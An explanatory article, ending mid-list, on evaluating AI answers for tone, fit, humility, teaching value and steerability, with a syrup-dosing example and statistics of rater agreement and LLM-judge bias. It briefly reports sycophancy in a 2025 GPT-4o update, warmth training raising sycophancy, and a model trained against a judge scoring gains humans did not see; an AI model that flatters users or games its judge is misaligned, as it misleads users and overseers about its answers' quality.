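# Tone, fit, humility, teaching value and steerability: judging AI answers beyond correctness

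## Five qualities a correct answer can lack

Response quality is everything that makes an AI system's answer good or bad for its reader. Correctness is usually the easiest part to measure, because researchers can give the system a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and count the matches. The other parts, which include tone, fit, humility, teaching value and steerability, concern how the system words its answer and what the reader can do with it. These five qualities matter most for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, because these models write a new answer to every question.

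A small sum shows how a right answer can miss on each. A nursing trainee has to give 250 mg of a medicine, and the syrup contains 100 mg in every 5 mL. The trainee asks a chatbot how many millilitres to draw up, and the model answers "12.5 mL". That is right: 100 mg in 5 mL is 20 mg in each millilitre, and 250 divided by 20 is 12.5. Anyone marking from an answer key would tick it and move on. But the same right number can come with any of these faults:

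- Tone is the attitude towards the reader that the wording conveys. If the model had begun "This is basic arithmetic, but", the trainee would have the dose and a reason not to ask next time.
- Fit is how well an answer suits the reader's culture, language, role and knowledge. Many British nursing students learn this sum as "what you want, over what you've got, times the volume it comes in". An answer in other terms than the ward's leaves them a translation to do. And if the ward stocks only 10 mL oral syringes, 12.5 mL means drawing up twice.
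- Humility is how openly and accurately a model signals the limits of what it knows. Here the answer rests entirely on the concentration that the trainee typed in. Manufacturers sell some syrups in more than one strength, and if the bottle actually contains 200 mg per 5 mL, then 12.5 mL delivers 500 mg, double the dose. A few words about checking the label would cover it.
- Teaching value is what the reader can understand or do afterwards that they couldn't before. The next patient needs 180 mg from a syrup of 120 mg per 5 mL, and "12.5 mL" is no help at all with that.
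- Steerability is how reliably users can move a model's output towards the goals they state. Suppose the trainee had written "quiz me instead". Then the right number is the one thing they asked the model to hold back.

The calculation gives 12.5 whoever asks, but the other five qualities depend on the reader, so no single rewrite works for everyone. Adding the formula, the label check and a word of encouragement improves the answer for the trainee, but a qualified nurse who wanted a quick check at the bedside then has to hunt for the number. A quiz suits someone studying at a desk the night before an exam, but it is a poor idea when a child is in pain.

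### Where the list comes from

The names of the five qualities come from Baihong Bao's essay *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), published by the Institute for Ethics in AI in Munich. Bao starts with two failures. A teacher's AI tool gives accurate feedback on an essay, but the student doesn't know what to try next. A software team's tool finds real bugs but explains them so badly that the new engineers end up more confused than confident. Bao grants that accuracy is necessary but worries about teams that track nothing else, because people improve the numbers on their dashboard, and users who dislike a system's manner tend to leave without complaining. Bao argues this from general experience and gives no retention figures, so the claim about users is a plausible hypothesis.

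To picture the trap, Bao draws a two-by-two grid with accuracy on one axis and the user's experience on the other. With the syrup filled in, it looks like this:

| | Poor experience | Good experience |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | "Passes tests, fails people": a sneering "12.5 mL" | The aim: 12.5 mL, with the working and the label check |
| Inaccurate | "The swamp": a curt "125 mL" | "Feels nice, is wrong": a patient, friendly lesson that ends at 6.25 mL |

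The picture is useful, but it makes the two axes look independent, and some experiments have found that training a model to sound warmer makes it less accurate. The single "experience" axis also combines things that don't always go together. For example, a trainee may resent the quiz but learn more from it than from a pleasant explanation.

Bao's complaint about existing evaluations is that they yield scores without reasons. Developers have task scores, satisfaction ratings and A/B tests, which show two versions of a product to different users and compare the results. What they lack is a link from the system's behaviour to how the person took it, and from there to what the person did next. Bao lists questions that such measurements can't yet answer:

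- When the model is unsure, do people notice, and do they choose differently? For the trainee: does a line about the label make them pick up the bottle and look? Bao is blunt that a confidence badge which changes nobody's behaviour is decoration.
- Can users explain the answer in their own words? Someone who can say why they divided by 20 can also spot a wrong answer. Someone who can't has to take the next one on trust, which is how Bao thinks over-reliance begins.
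- When the model misreads the situation, does its repair make things better? Say the trainee comes back with "sorry, it's the 200 mg bottle". By Bao's standard a good repair clears up the misreading and gives a way forward, so: 6.25 mL, and here is what changed. A polite apology followed by 12.5 mL again would be worse than the original slip.
- Do different communities find the same answer equally respectful and useful, and if not, does the trouble lie in the language, the examples or some hidden assumption?
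- Do people get a healthy breadth of options without drowning in them?

Multiple-choice benchmarks don't measure these five qualities, so researchers use rubrics (written lists of criteria) and language-model judges.

These concerns are much older than chatbots. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice started from the idea that conversation is cooperative, with listeners assuming that a speaker is trying to move the exchange along. He sorted their assumptions into four maxims: the speaker gives as much information as the purpose needs and no more (quantity), avoids saying what they believe to be false or lack evidence for (quality), is relevant (relation), and is clear, brief and orderly (manner). Listeners who assume cooperation also read meaning into what a speaker leaves out, and Grice called a meaning inferred this way an implicature. In the syrup example, a bare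 "12.5 mL" carries the implicature that nothing else needs checking. A model can therefore mislead people about its certainty without saying anything false. Grice's work offers less support for judging tone, since he mentioned politeness only in passing, as a social rule outside the four maxims.

Engineers reached a similar conclusion through their work on recommender systems, the software that suggests films, books or products. For years they judged these systems by how well the predictions matched people's known ratings. In *Being Accurate Is Not Enough*, McNee, Riedl and Konstan (2006) objected that a travel recommender might make excellent predictions while suggesting only places the user has already been, and nobody would want it. A year earlier, in *Improving Recommendation Lists Through Topic Diversification*, Ziegler and colleagues had found that mixing more topics into lists of recommended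 books lowered measured accuracy but raised readers' satisfaction. Bao applies this lesson to language models and adds that the problem is harder there. A recommender's owner can remove bad items from a fixed catalogue, but nobody can remove a language model's bad replies in advance, because it writes each one on the spot.

The third ancestor is the slogan "helpful, honest, and harmless", which Askell and colleagues at Anthropic proposed as a standard for AI assistants in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Much of the field adopted it. Bao treats it as the lowest of three levels, the minimum for releasing a system. At the second level, the system notices when an answer could lead to a bad outcome and steers the person to a safer step, such as a double-check. At the third, it adapts its behaviour to the person, the goal and the moment. The slogan is too coarse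 to distinguish the versions of the syrup answer, because even "12.5 mL" alone is helpful, honest and, if the label agrees, harmless.

### How an answer gets its manner

A language model's manner comes from several stages of work, and they leave different marks.

In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers so that it better predicts what comes next. That text includes nursing textbooks, exam papers and forum arguments, so the model learns how to calculate doses and many ways of talking about it. Nothing at this stage selects one manner over another. Given the trainee's question, a model fresh from pretraining might well continue with a second exam question, because one exam question often follows another in print.

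Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a chosen set of examples. For a chatbot, the examples are mostly conversations with good replies, and the model learns to play one part in them. OpenAI (2025) explains in its published rules for model behaviour that its models have had this training and play the part of "the assistant". This is the first stage at which a developer's taste affects the model's answers. If the example replies show their working, the model usually will too.

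Preference training then moves the chatbot towards answers that people prefer. In the most common form, people called raters see two replies to the same question and pick the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict those picks and adjusts the chatbot towards replies that this model scores highly. Raters may pick a reply because it is correct or because it is charming. If they tend to prefer a confident answer to one with a caveat, the chatbot gives fewer caveats, including correct ones.

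In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, and the new version was excessively sycophantic, agreeing with users or flattering them at the cost of truth. The update included an additional reward signal based on user feedback. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how closely models follow their developers' published rules, cites the episode because OpenAI's own rules discouraged sycophancy.

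The last layer is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer or user places before the conversation. It changes the model's input but not its training, so it is quick and cheap to alter. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a January 2026 "Personality System Prompt Update" that made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational and better at adapting its tone to context. Users could also adjust the base style and tone, and characteristics such as warmth and emoji use, in the settings menu.

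The same notes contain some support for Bao from a developer. Announcing an update to GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, OpenAI wrote that tone, relevance and conversational flow are "nuanced problems that don't always show up in benchmarks" but determine whether ChatGPT feels helpful or frustrating. It listed fewer unnecessary caveats among the improvements. Someone has to decide which caveats are unnecessary, including whether an answer needs the reminder to check the label on the syrup.

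### What the developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents that set out how their models should behave. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in May 2024 and reorganised it around five values on October 29, 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Anthropic's document is a "constitution" for its model Claude, dated January 2026. Amanda Askell wrote most of it, and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts.

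These documents are also training material. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses the constitution to create synthetic training data and to rank candidate responses, so it is part of both the fine-tuning and preference stages. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new Specs and found that OpenAI still relies on principles and rules of action, while Anthropic stresses character and virtue.

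OpenAI now prescribes less about tone. Newsroom America reports that it is retiring most of its detailed style guidance and wants style to adapt to what people prefer. The old text had whole sections on "love humanity" and "be curious", and Mowshowitz thinks it is a mistake to downplay these as matters of style, because loving humanity is not a style. People may also prefer flattery, so OpenAI needs a separate rule that the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear, as Constantin (2026) puts it in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's constitution*, treat tone as a matter of honesty. Claude may choose with compassion what to emphasise and how to frame it, as long as the framing doesn't mislead. They also count lecturing people who didn't ask for it as a failure.

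In the new Spec, fit mainly means using context. OpenAI added a subsection on how the model should use past conversations, memories and other evidence to infer what a person wants. The Spec's value of care also includes following "relevant social and professional norms", which for the trainee would be the ward's. As Mowshowitz summarises it, the model should adjust to what is known about the user without overgeneralising from it or letting it override the details of the request. Anthropic says Claude should meet the standards a person has in mind but would never think to state.

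Both companies ask for humility. OpenAI wants the model to be truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about, and by August 2026 it had added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The October 2025 edition has an example close to the syrup case. OpenAI listed "providing incorrect medication dosages" among the errors a model can make while fully understanding its task, and its remedies include expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves. Anthropic asks for calibration, which means Claude should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has grounds for.

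Teaching value is not one of the five values. The closest is human agency, which OpenAI explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In a passage of the new Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI writes that a model that optimises for immediate approval wastes its abilities, while one that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks "paternalism or worse". The model may raise considerations that the user might welcome on reflection, and then the user decides. That seems to allow the model to offer to go through the method with the trainee, but not to withhold the number for the trainee's own good. Askell and Carlsmith draw nearly the same line. Relying on Claude is fine where the person would endorse it on reflection, and someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. This changes once the person has said they want to improve,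 as a trainee does by typing "quiz me instead".

OpenAI has worked out steerability in the most detail. Its chain of command ranks instructions by authority, which OpenAI says is meant to maximise "steerability and control for users and developers". Root rules, which nobody can override, come first, followed by system rules that only OpenAI can set, then the instructions of developers who build products on the model, then those of users. Guidelines come last. They are weak defaults that even an implied request can override, so a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing. Mowshowitz found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged in the new edition. If a hospital builds a dosing tool and tells the model to reply with a number only, that instruction outranks the trainee's "quiz me instead", so the model should refuse the quiz. Anthropic uses similar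 layers, with businesses adjusting Claude's defaults within Anthropic's limits and users adjusting them within what the business allows.

Mowshowitz's main criticism, which applies to all five qualities, is that the Spec is necessarily about trade-offs, but many of its new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in a hard case. The syrup example would become a hard case if the trainee who asked for a quiz added that the patient is waiting.

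Anthropic acknowledges in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that Claude's outputs might not always match the document's ideals, and OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. On its alignment blog, OpenAI reported overall compliance scores in the mid-to-high 80s for its later GPT-5 models, using prompts that cover every part of the Spec concerned with text-only conversation. Because these scores average over everything from safety rules and refusals to tone, a model could score that high and still be curt with the trainee.

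## How answers are scored when there is no answer key

Researchers can confirm by arithmetic that 12.5 mL is the right dose, but they have no comparable check for whether the answer was condescending, so they have to build their own measure of tone. Most choose a quality, define what counts as more or less of it, collect scores from raters, check that the raters agree, and combine the scores into one figure. The raters may be people or LLM judges, which are language models used in place of people. Each step leaves room for choice, enough that two recent studies of tone reached opposite conclusions about whether people agree on it.

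### Writing the criteria

Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025), in *MENLO*, wanted to know whether chatbot answers in 47 language varieties read as if a native speaker had written them. Because nobody can score that directly, they split it into fluency, tone, local tone and local factuality, and split tone again into being helpful, insightful, engaging and fair. They wrote a five-level rubric for each part. On the rubric for insight and engagement, an offensive and distant answer gets a 1, and an answer that offers some insights "but feels dry" gets a 3.

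*COACH meets QUORUM* (Ng, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) used a much lighter approach. COACH is a program that writes lifestyle advice based on the diary entries of Dutch cancer patients and survivors, and QUORUM is the team's scheme for evaluating it. Six specialists from a Dutch cancer information site read the advice and rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, with the statement "the response has the right tone".

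Raters can work from a rubric that defines good tone or from a bare statement that leaves the definition to them. Either can be reasonable, but whoever writes the rubric has already taken a view of good tone, just as someone who writes a tutoring rubric takes a view of good teaching by awarding points for holding back the solution.

### Ratings or comparisons

Raters can grade each answer on a scale, or look at two answers and pick the better one. Picking is easier, because nobody has to decide what a 3 means, but it produces wins and losses instead of scores. The usual way to convert them is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every answer, or every AI system, a strength, and assumes that

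probability that A beats B = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

where a and b are the two strengths. The odds of A beating B are then exp(a − b), so only the gap matters.

Suppose 20 trainees compare the bare "12.5 mL" with a version that adds a reminder to check the label, and 15 of them prefer the reminder. The odds are 3 to 1, so the score gap is ln 3, or about 1.10. If the bare version also beats the sneering one by 2 to 1, a gap of about 0.69, the model predicts that the version with the reminder will beat the sneering one by 6 to 1, or 86% of the time, even though nobody has compared those two. A leaderboard can therefore rank many models without comparing every pair.

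The model can also go wrong here, because it places every answer on a single line from worse to better. Trainees and qualified nurses want different things from the syrup answer. Combining their votes may produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which no set of strengths can reproduce.

Elo ratings, borrowed from chess, have the same form in different units. *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) ranks chatbot answers with an Elo formula in which a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. On that scale, the trainees' 3 to 1 preference would be a gap of about 191 points. Preference training commonly uses the same mathematics. Developers fit the model that predicts raters' picks so that the gap between two answers' predicted scores matches the odds that raters prefer one to the other.

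### Do the raters agree?

If two raters give the same answer a 2 and a 5, their average of 3.5 describes neither opinion. Researchers therefore report inter-rater agreement, and a common measure is Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is how far apart raters' scores are on the same answer. Expected disagreement is how far apart two scores would be if drawn at random from all the scores. Alpha is 1 when raters always match, 0 when they match no better than random draws, and negative when they do worse. For ordered scales, researchers often square the differences, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap.

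Here are two raters scoring tone on two sets of four answers:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed set, rater A | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Mixed set, rater B | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Polished set, rater A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Polished set, rater B | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In both sets, the raters agree on two answers and differ by one point on the other two. The squared differences are 1, 0, 0 and 1, so the observed disagreement is 0.5 in each set. In the mixed set, the average squared difference between two scores drawn at random is 4, so alpha is 1 − 0.5/4 = 0.875. In the polished set, nearly every score is a 4, so that average is only 0.43 and alpha is 1 − 0.5/0.43, or about −0.17. A reader who saw only the coefficients would trust one pair of raters and dismiss the other, even though both pairs disagreed by the same amount.

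In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) simulated a judge with a fixed error rate of 4.72% and changed only how much the answers varied in quality. KR-20, a related coefficient that measures how consistently a set of yes-or-no criteria ranks answers, ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. Zhu recommends printing the spread of the scored answers next to any reliability figure.

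The plain percentage of matching scores can be misleading. Say two raters each flag 5 answers in 100 as condescending and never flag the same one. They agree on 90% of the answers but never on which ones are condescending. Cohen's kappa, a measure for two raters, accounts for the agreement expected by chance. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) defines it as the observed agreement minus the expected agreement, divided by 1 minus the expected agreement. Two raters who each flag 5% at random would agree 90.5% of the time, so kappa in this example is (0.90 − 0.905)/0.095, or about −0.05. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found the same problem in practice, with some pairs of judges showing high raw overlap but a kappa or alpha near zero or below, mostly where one verdict dominated.

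Many studies use a cut-off. *RECOM* (2026), for example, treats an alpha of 0.80 or more as reliable. Because alpha falls when scores have little spread, a fixed cut-off is a rough guide at best. When all the answers are decent, it will tend to fail raters who are otherwise reliable.

### Combining scores from strict and lenient raters

The simplest way to combine scores is to take the mean or a majority vote. That works well if the same people score everything. In the COACH study, each expert scored between 12 and 25 of the 50 replies, and their average correctness scores ranged from 2.75 to 4.88. A reply scored by the expert with the lowest average may look worse than an identical reply scored by the expert with the highest.

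The many-facet Rasch model, from educational testing, tries to separate the answer from the person marking it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the equation for exam candidates. Put answers in the candidates' place and it reads

log(chance of score k / chance of score k − 1) = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold k

Each answer has a quality, each criterion a difficulty and each rater a severity, while the threshold reflects how hard it is to get from one score to the next. For example, an answer might have a quality of 2.0 and be scored on a criterion of difficulty 0.5, with a threshold of 0.5 for moving from a 3 to a 4. If the rater is lenient, with a severity of −0.5, subtracting the other three terms from quality gives 1.5, and the rater is about 4.5 times as likely to give a 4 as a 3. If the rater is strict, with a severity of 1.0, the result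 is 0 and the two scores are equally likely. So a 4 from the lenient rater and a 3 from the strict one may both be consistent with the same quality. The software estimates all the terms together, which requires raters to score some of the same answers. If a rater shares no answers with anyone else, low scores might mean that the rater is harsh or that the answers were bad.

Under this model, raters don't have to agree. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) states that two raters of very different severity should give different scores, and that the analyst needs each of them to apply the criteria consistently. It also warns that reliable ratings can still be biased, as when raters agree closely because they share a prejudice.

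### Why two studies of tone disagree

Whitehouse and colleagues collected 81,014 annotations in all and reached an alpha of 0.86 for tone, the highest of their four qualities. Ng and colleagues got 0.150 for tone, 0.272 for length and 0.602 for correctness, and concluded that tone and length are very subjective.

| Scoring of tone | Whitehouse and colleagues | Ng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 429 annotators, screened with tests | 6 cancer information specialists |
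| Material | Two answers to each of 1,410 prompts | 50 pieces of advice from one system |
| Instructions | Five-level written rubrics with examples | One statement to agree or disagree with |
| Raters per item | At least 3 | 2 |
| Mean score and standard deviation | 3.48, 1.35 | 3.73, 0.75 |
| Alpha | 0.86 | 0.150 |

The standard deviations explain a good deal of this. The Dutch experts read 50 replies from one carefully instructed system, and their scores bunched just below 4, much like the polished set above. For squared differences, expected disagreement is about twice the square of the standard deviation, so it was roughly 1.1 for the experts and 3.6 for MENLO's raters. An alpha of 0.150 implies that the experts' observed disagreement was about 0.96. If they had disagreed by just as much over a set of answers as varied as MENLO's, their alpha would have been 1 − 0.96/3.6, or about 0.74.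 This estimate is rough and assumes that both teams squared the differences, but it suggests that the experts were much better at judging tone than 0.150 makes them look.

MENLO's own figures show the same pattern. Whitehouse and colleagues also counted how often two raters came within one point of each other. Tone had the lowest rate of the four qualities, at 77% of pairs, but the highest alpha and the widest spread of scores. The wide spread doesn't fully explain the mismatch, though. If 23% of pairs were at least two points apart, the observed disagreement was at least 0.92, which with a standard deviation of 1.35 limits alpha to about 0.75. The published alpha of 0.86 presumably uses a different measure of distance or weights the ratings differently.

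Instructions and rater selection also made a difference. In a pilot of MENLO, the researchers rated local tone in five languages they spoke and struggled to agree. They then rewrote the prompts and guidelines and recruited annotators who had to pass a test, with one or two expert annotators per language giving feedback. The share of ratings within one point rose from 75% to 84% across the five languages, though in Italian it fell from 79% to 71%. Because the prompts, guidelines and raters all changed, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the rubric and how much from excluding people who read it differently.

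Two MENLO raters could agree on a tone score mostly by noticing which answer was more thorough. Under the published tone rubric, an answer loses marks for incomplete or inaccurate information and gains them for complete coverage. To count as helpful in tone, it must follow the user's instructions as well as sound caring. Using "unique tools (e.g. Reels plugin)" also counts towards the top grades. Reels is a video product of Meta, where the researchers work.

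The Dutch experts had no definition to work from, and their remarks show a real difference of opinion about tone. About a quarter of the 79 remarks were complaints about tone and language, such as that the advice was too condescending, too direct or unsympathetic. Some experts objected to exclamation marks and commands, while others were content with the tone. The disagreement can't be explained only by some experts scoring more strictly than others, because the experts' average scores varied more on correctness than on tone, yet they agreed more on correctness. The app's users rated the tone higher than the experts did, with an average of 4.32 from 19 users against the experts' 3.73.

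A high alpha among raters using a rubric shows that trained people can apply it consistently, so another team could expect similar scores. This consistency is useful because nobody can track a quality if its score depends on who rates it. But a high alpha doesn't show that readers who have never seen the rubric would react the same way. Testing that requires comparing the scores with what those readers feel or do. Where people want different things, the rubric imposes one standard, and their disagreement doesn't appear in the data.

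### When one quality leaks into another

The psychologist Edward Thorndike described the halo effect in 1920: people who like someone in general tend to rate them well on everything. The same happens when people rate text. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to mark ten kinds of error in answers from several models of the time, and included some answers that belonged to a different question. The crowdworkers marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, even though the mismatch didn't make their facts any less true. Their low opinion of the answers seems to have led them to report other faults.

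The team then varied how confident the answers sounded by giving the models a hidden instruction to be either authoritative and persuasive or cautious and uncertain. The researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves and compared their findings with the crowd's. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them when the answer was assertive. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and asserted less. Assertiveness also correlated 0.68 with the overall quality score. Hosking and colleagues admit that the direction of cause is unclear, since good answers may simply sound more confident. But the comparison on factual errors doesn't depend on that correlation, and it is the more worrying result for anyone using such ratings to train a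 model, because raters who overlook mistakes in confident answers will reward confidence.

Length can also sway judges. Wu and Aji had GPT-4 write answers to 40 general questions in 12 versions, varying the length, the number of factual errors and the quality of the English. Crowdworkers' ratings gave a correct answer of about 50 words 970 Elo points, and an answer of about 100 words with several major factual errors 1025. One of those errors was advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day against stress. Experts scored the correct answer higher, at 1029 to 892. GPT-4, acting as judge, also marked down the major errors, but it scored a long answer with several minor errors at 1206 and a short correct one at 1096, which implies that the flawed answer would win about 65% of the time. To counter this, Wu and Aji asked for separate ratings of accuracy, helpfulness and language. This clearly improved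 GPT-4's judgements of accuracy but did little for the crowdworkers'.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five newer models as judges and found that they differ in whether they favor longer answers. The two answers in each test pair had equally good content, so a fair judge would call a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, while GPT-4o was close to neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answer, at −0.12. All five did well when the longer answer was more complete.

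Formatting mattered more. With identical content, four of the five judges preferred headings, bullets and bold type over plain prose, with bias scores from +0.40 to +0.76. GPT-4o was again the exception, at +0.10. The preference might be justified, since bullets can help a reader, so Soumik asked two people to judge 30 of the pairs. In this small check, they chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while the four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

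Some leaderboards now try to subtract these effects. AlpacaEval, which uses an LLM judge, adopted win rates corrected for length, a method that Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024, and Chatbot Arena, where the public votes, offers "style control". The arithmetic is an extra term in the Bradley–Terry model:

log odds that A beats B = a − b + weight × (A's length and formatting − B's)

The votes determine the weight, and the leaderboard then ranks the models by a and b alone. Suppose one model beats another 3 to 1, a gap of 1.10, and the fitted bonus for its longer, more heavily formatted answers is 0.60. Subtracting the bonus leaves a gap of 0.50, which lowers the model's expected win rate from 75% to 62%.

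The correction is blunt because longer answers often contain something useful. The reminder to check the syrup label makes an answer longer, so removing the length bonus also removes part of the credit for the reminder. Corrections can also reverse the bias. RewardBench, a test for models that score answers, required each preferred answer to be no longer than the rejected one. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that, as a result, always picking the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time. They also built predictors that use only surface features, such as length, punctuation and formatting. These matched 67.4% of the votes in MT-Bench, a collection of human votes on chatbot answers, where guessing would match 50%. They couldn't tell whether this is because people really prefer longer answers or because of something about the collection. Either way,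 a judge could match those votes fairly often without understanding the answers.

### Language models as judges

Human raters are slow and expensive, so LLM judges now do much of this scoring. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* cites a sensible rule from exam research that an automated rater should be treated as one more rater, whose agreement, severity and fairness someone has to demonstrate.

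Whitehouse and colleagues found that model judges agreed with humans considerably more often when they saw two answers at once. They gave eight models the MENLO rubrics and had them grade answers either one at a time or in pairs, where the judge still graded each answer separately but could see both. Grading in pairs improved the match with human preferences by roughly 10 to 18 percentage points, more than showing the judge three graded examples did. Even so, the best untrained judge picked the same winner, or the same tie, as the humans only 59% of the time. Rubrics raised that agreement by about 2.5 points when the judge saw one answer and about 1 point when it saw two, probably because the second answer already gives the judge something to compare against.

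The team then trained a judge on the human scores and used it as the reward for a small model, Qwen3-4B, to see whether the model would write more like a native speaker. The model improved, but in the ten languages where people checked, a separate trained judge put the gain at 0.86 points on the five-point scale, more than twice the 0.36 points that human raters gave it. People preferred the old model's answer in 35% of comparisons, while the judge preferred it in about 10%. Whitehouse and colleagues suspect that judges may favour a caricature of native style.

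The most thorough evidence on severity is an audit by Sunkavalli (2026), *LLM Judges as Raters*. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses before collecting the data, then had 12 models score student essays, each essay at least three times. There were 977 Portuguese essays, written as practice for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and 1,400 English essays. Essays differ from chatbot replies, and none of the 12 models is among the strongest now available, but essays are useful here because researchers have long studied how raters score them.

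On the Brazilian exam's scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human reference and the harshest 189 below, a spread of 219 points on the same essays. Yet all 12 judges correlated with the human scores about equally well, between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation measures whether a judge puts essays in a similar order, so subtracting 189 points from every essay wouldn't change it. On the English essays, the judges' spread was 15% to 33% of the scale, while the two trained humans who marked each set differed by about 1%. These differences matter most when there is a pass mark. With the pass mark at 600 points, 56% of all the essays passed under the human reference but failed under one inexpensive judge. Correcting that judge's average offset with 100 human-scored essays reduced this to 10%, but another 16% then passed that the human reference had failed.

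All five version changes that Sunkavalli tested changed how severely the judge scored, by more than chance would explain. Scores fell by 133 points from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 and rose by 125 from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite. A company that swapped judges halfway through a year could think its chatbot had become ruder when only the judge had changed. Sunkavalli's fix, which takes little work, is to re-score a fixed set of answers with each new version. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts reliably. Averaging several scores from the same judge doesn't help, because it makes the score steadier but no closer to the human one.

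The audit also measured halo, the correlation that remains between a judge's sub-scores after the statistical model accounts for the essay's overall quality. The median was 0.31 when a judge gave all five sub-scores in one call. Scoring each criterion in a separate call cut it to 0.16, and five of the six judges tested this way improved. It is unclear whether judges have more halo than people. The comparison planned in advance suggested that judges were at or above the human range, but it compared judges scoring Portuguese essays with people scoring English ones. When Sunkavalli compared both on the same English essays, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. There is therefore no credible evidence that judges are worse, but Sunkavalli ran this second check only after seeing the first result and calls for a new study.

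Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found that judges mostly make the same mistakes, so using several may not guard against them. They compared LLM judges and two cheaper classifier-like models on seven collections with graded human scores, including learner essays, dialogues and assistant replies. In every collection, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. The judges' more expensive sibling models repeated the same errors. Alpha among LLM judges can therefore be high because of a shared bias, the reason the hate speech researchers gave.

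All of these tests compare a judge's scores with other scores. Chen and colleagues tested judges more directly by changing what the text meant. They edited sentences making scientific claims and asked seven judges how well each claim matched its evidence. Some edits changed only the surface, such as word order or formatting. Others made the claim go further than the evidence allowed, either by covering more cases ("in this basin" becomes "in all basins") or by sounding more certain ("may improve" becomes "improves"). Three human annotators independently decided whether each edit had changed the claim, and the researchers counted only the changes that a majority confirmed.

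On average, the judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the surface edits, but they changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that altered the meaning. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict on 56% of the meaning-altering edits, and the worst on 9%. Every judge changed its verdict more often when an edit broadened a claim than when it made the claim more certain. Most of the seven judges were small, inexpensive models, so stronger ones may well do better, and scientific sentences are a narrow sample.

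The judges were weakest on hedges, words such as "may" and "probably" that make a claim less certain. When an edit deleted a hedge, they changed their verdict 21% of the time. This matters for humility because a developer who uses judges like these to reward answers will usually give "the bottle is probably 100 mg per 5 mL" and "the bottle is 100 mg per 5 mL" the same score.

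## Tone: what it is made of and how readers react

One reason the Dutch cancer specialists disagreed about "the right tone" is that the phrase covers several things at once. An answer can be polite and cold, or friendly and condescending, and a single score doesn't show which of these a rater disliked. It helps to separate seven components:

| Component | Wording that conveys it | In the syrup answer |
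|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Sympathy, reassurance, "we", phrases that validate the reader | "It makes sense to double-check this." |
| Politeness | "Please", thanks, requests in place of commands | "Could you check the label first?" |
| Formality | Technical nouns, full sentences, no contractions | "The required volume is 12.5 mL." |
| Directness | The answer first, commands, few softeners | "Draw up 12.5 mL." |
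| Condescension | "Basic", "simply", "obviously", praise for something trivial | "You simply divide." |
| Enthusiasm | Exclamation marks, emojis, compliments on the question | "Great question!" |
| Human-likeness | "I", small talk, claims to feelings or a past | "I used to find these tricky too." |

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, define warmth as the degree to which a model's outputs lead users to infer good intent. They made models warmer by training them on replies with more empathy, more inclusive pronouns, more validation and a more informal style. Their "cold" style is direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The two styles differ in formality and directness as well as warmth, so a reader who prefers one may be reacting to any of the three.

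Here is the syrup answer in three tones, with the same facts each time:

- Formal: "The required volume is 12.5 mL (250 mg at 20 mg per mL). Please verify that the label states 100 mg per 5 mL before administration."
- Warm: "These sums are easy to slip on, so it's good that you're checking. There are 20 mg in each mL, so you need 12.5 mL. Have a quick look at the label to make sure it's 100 mg per 5 mL."
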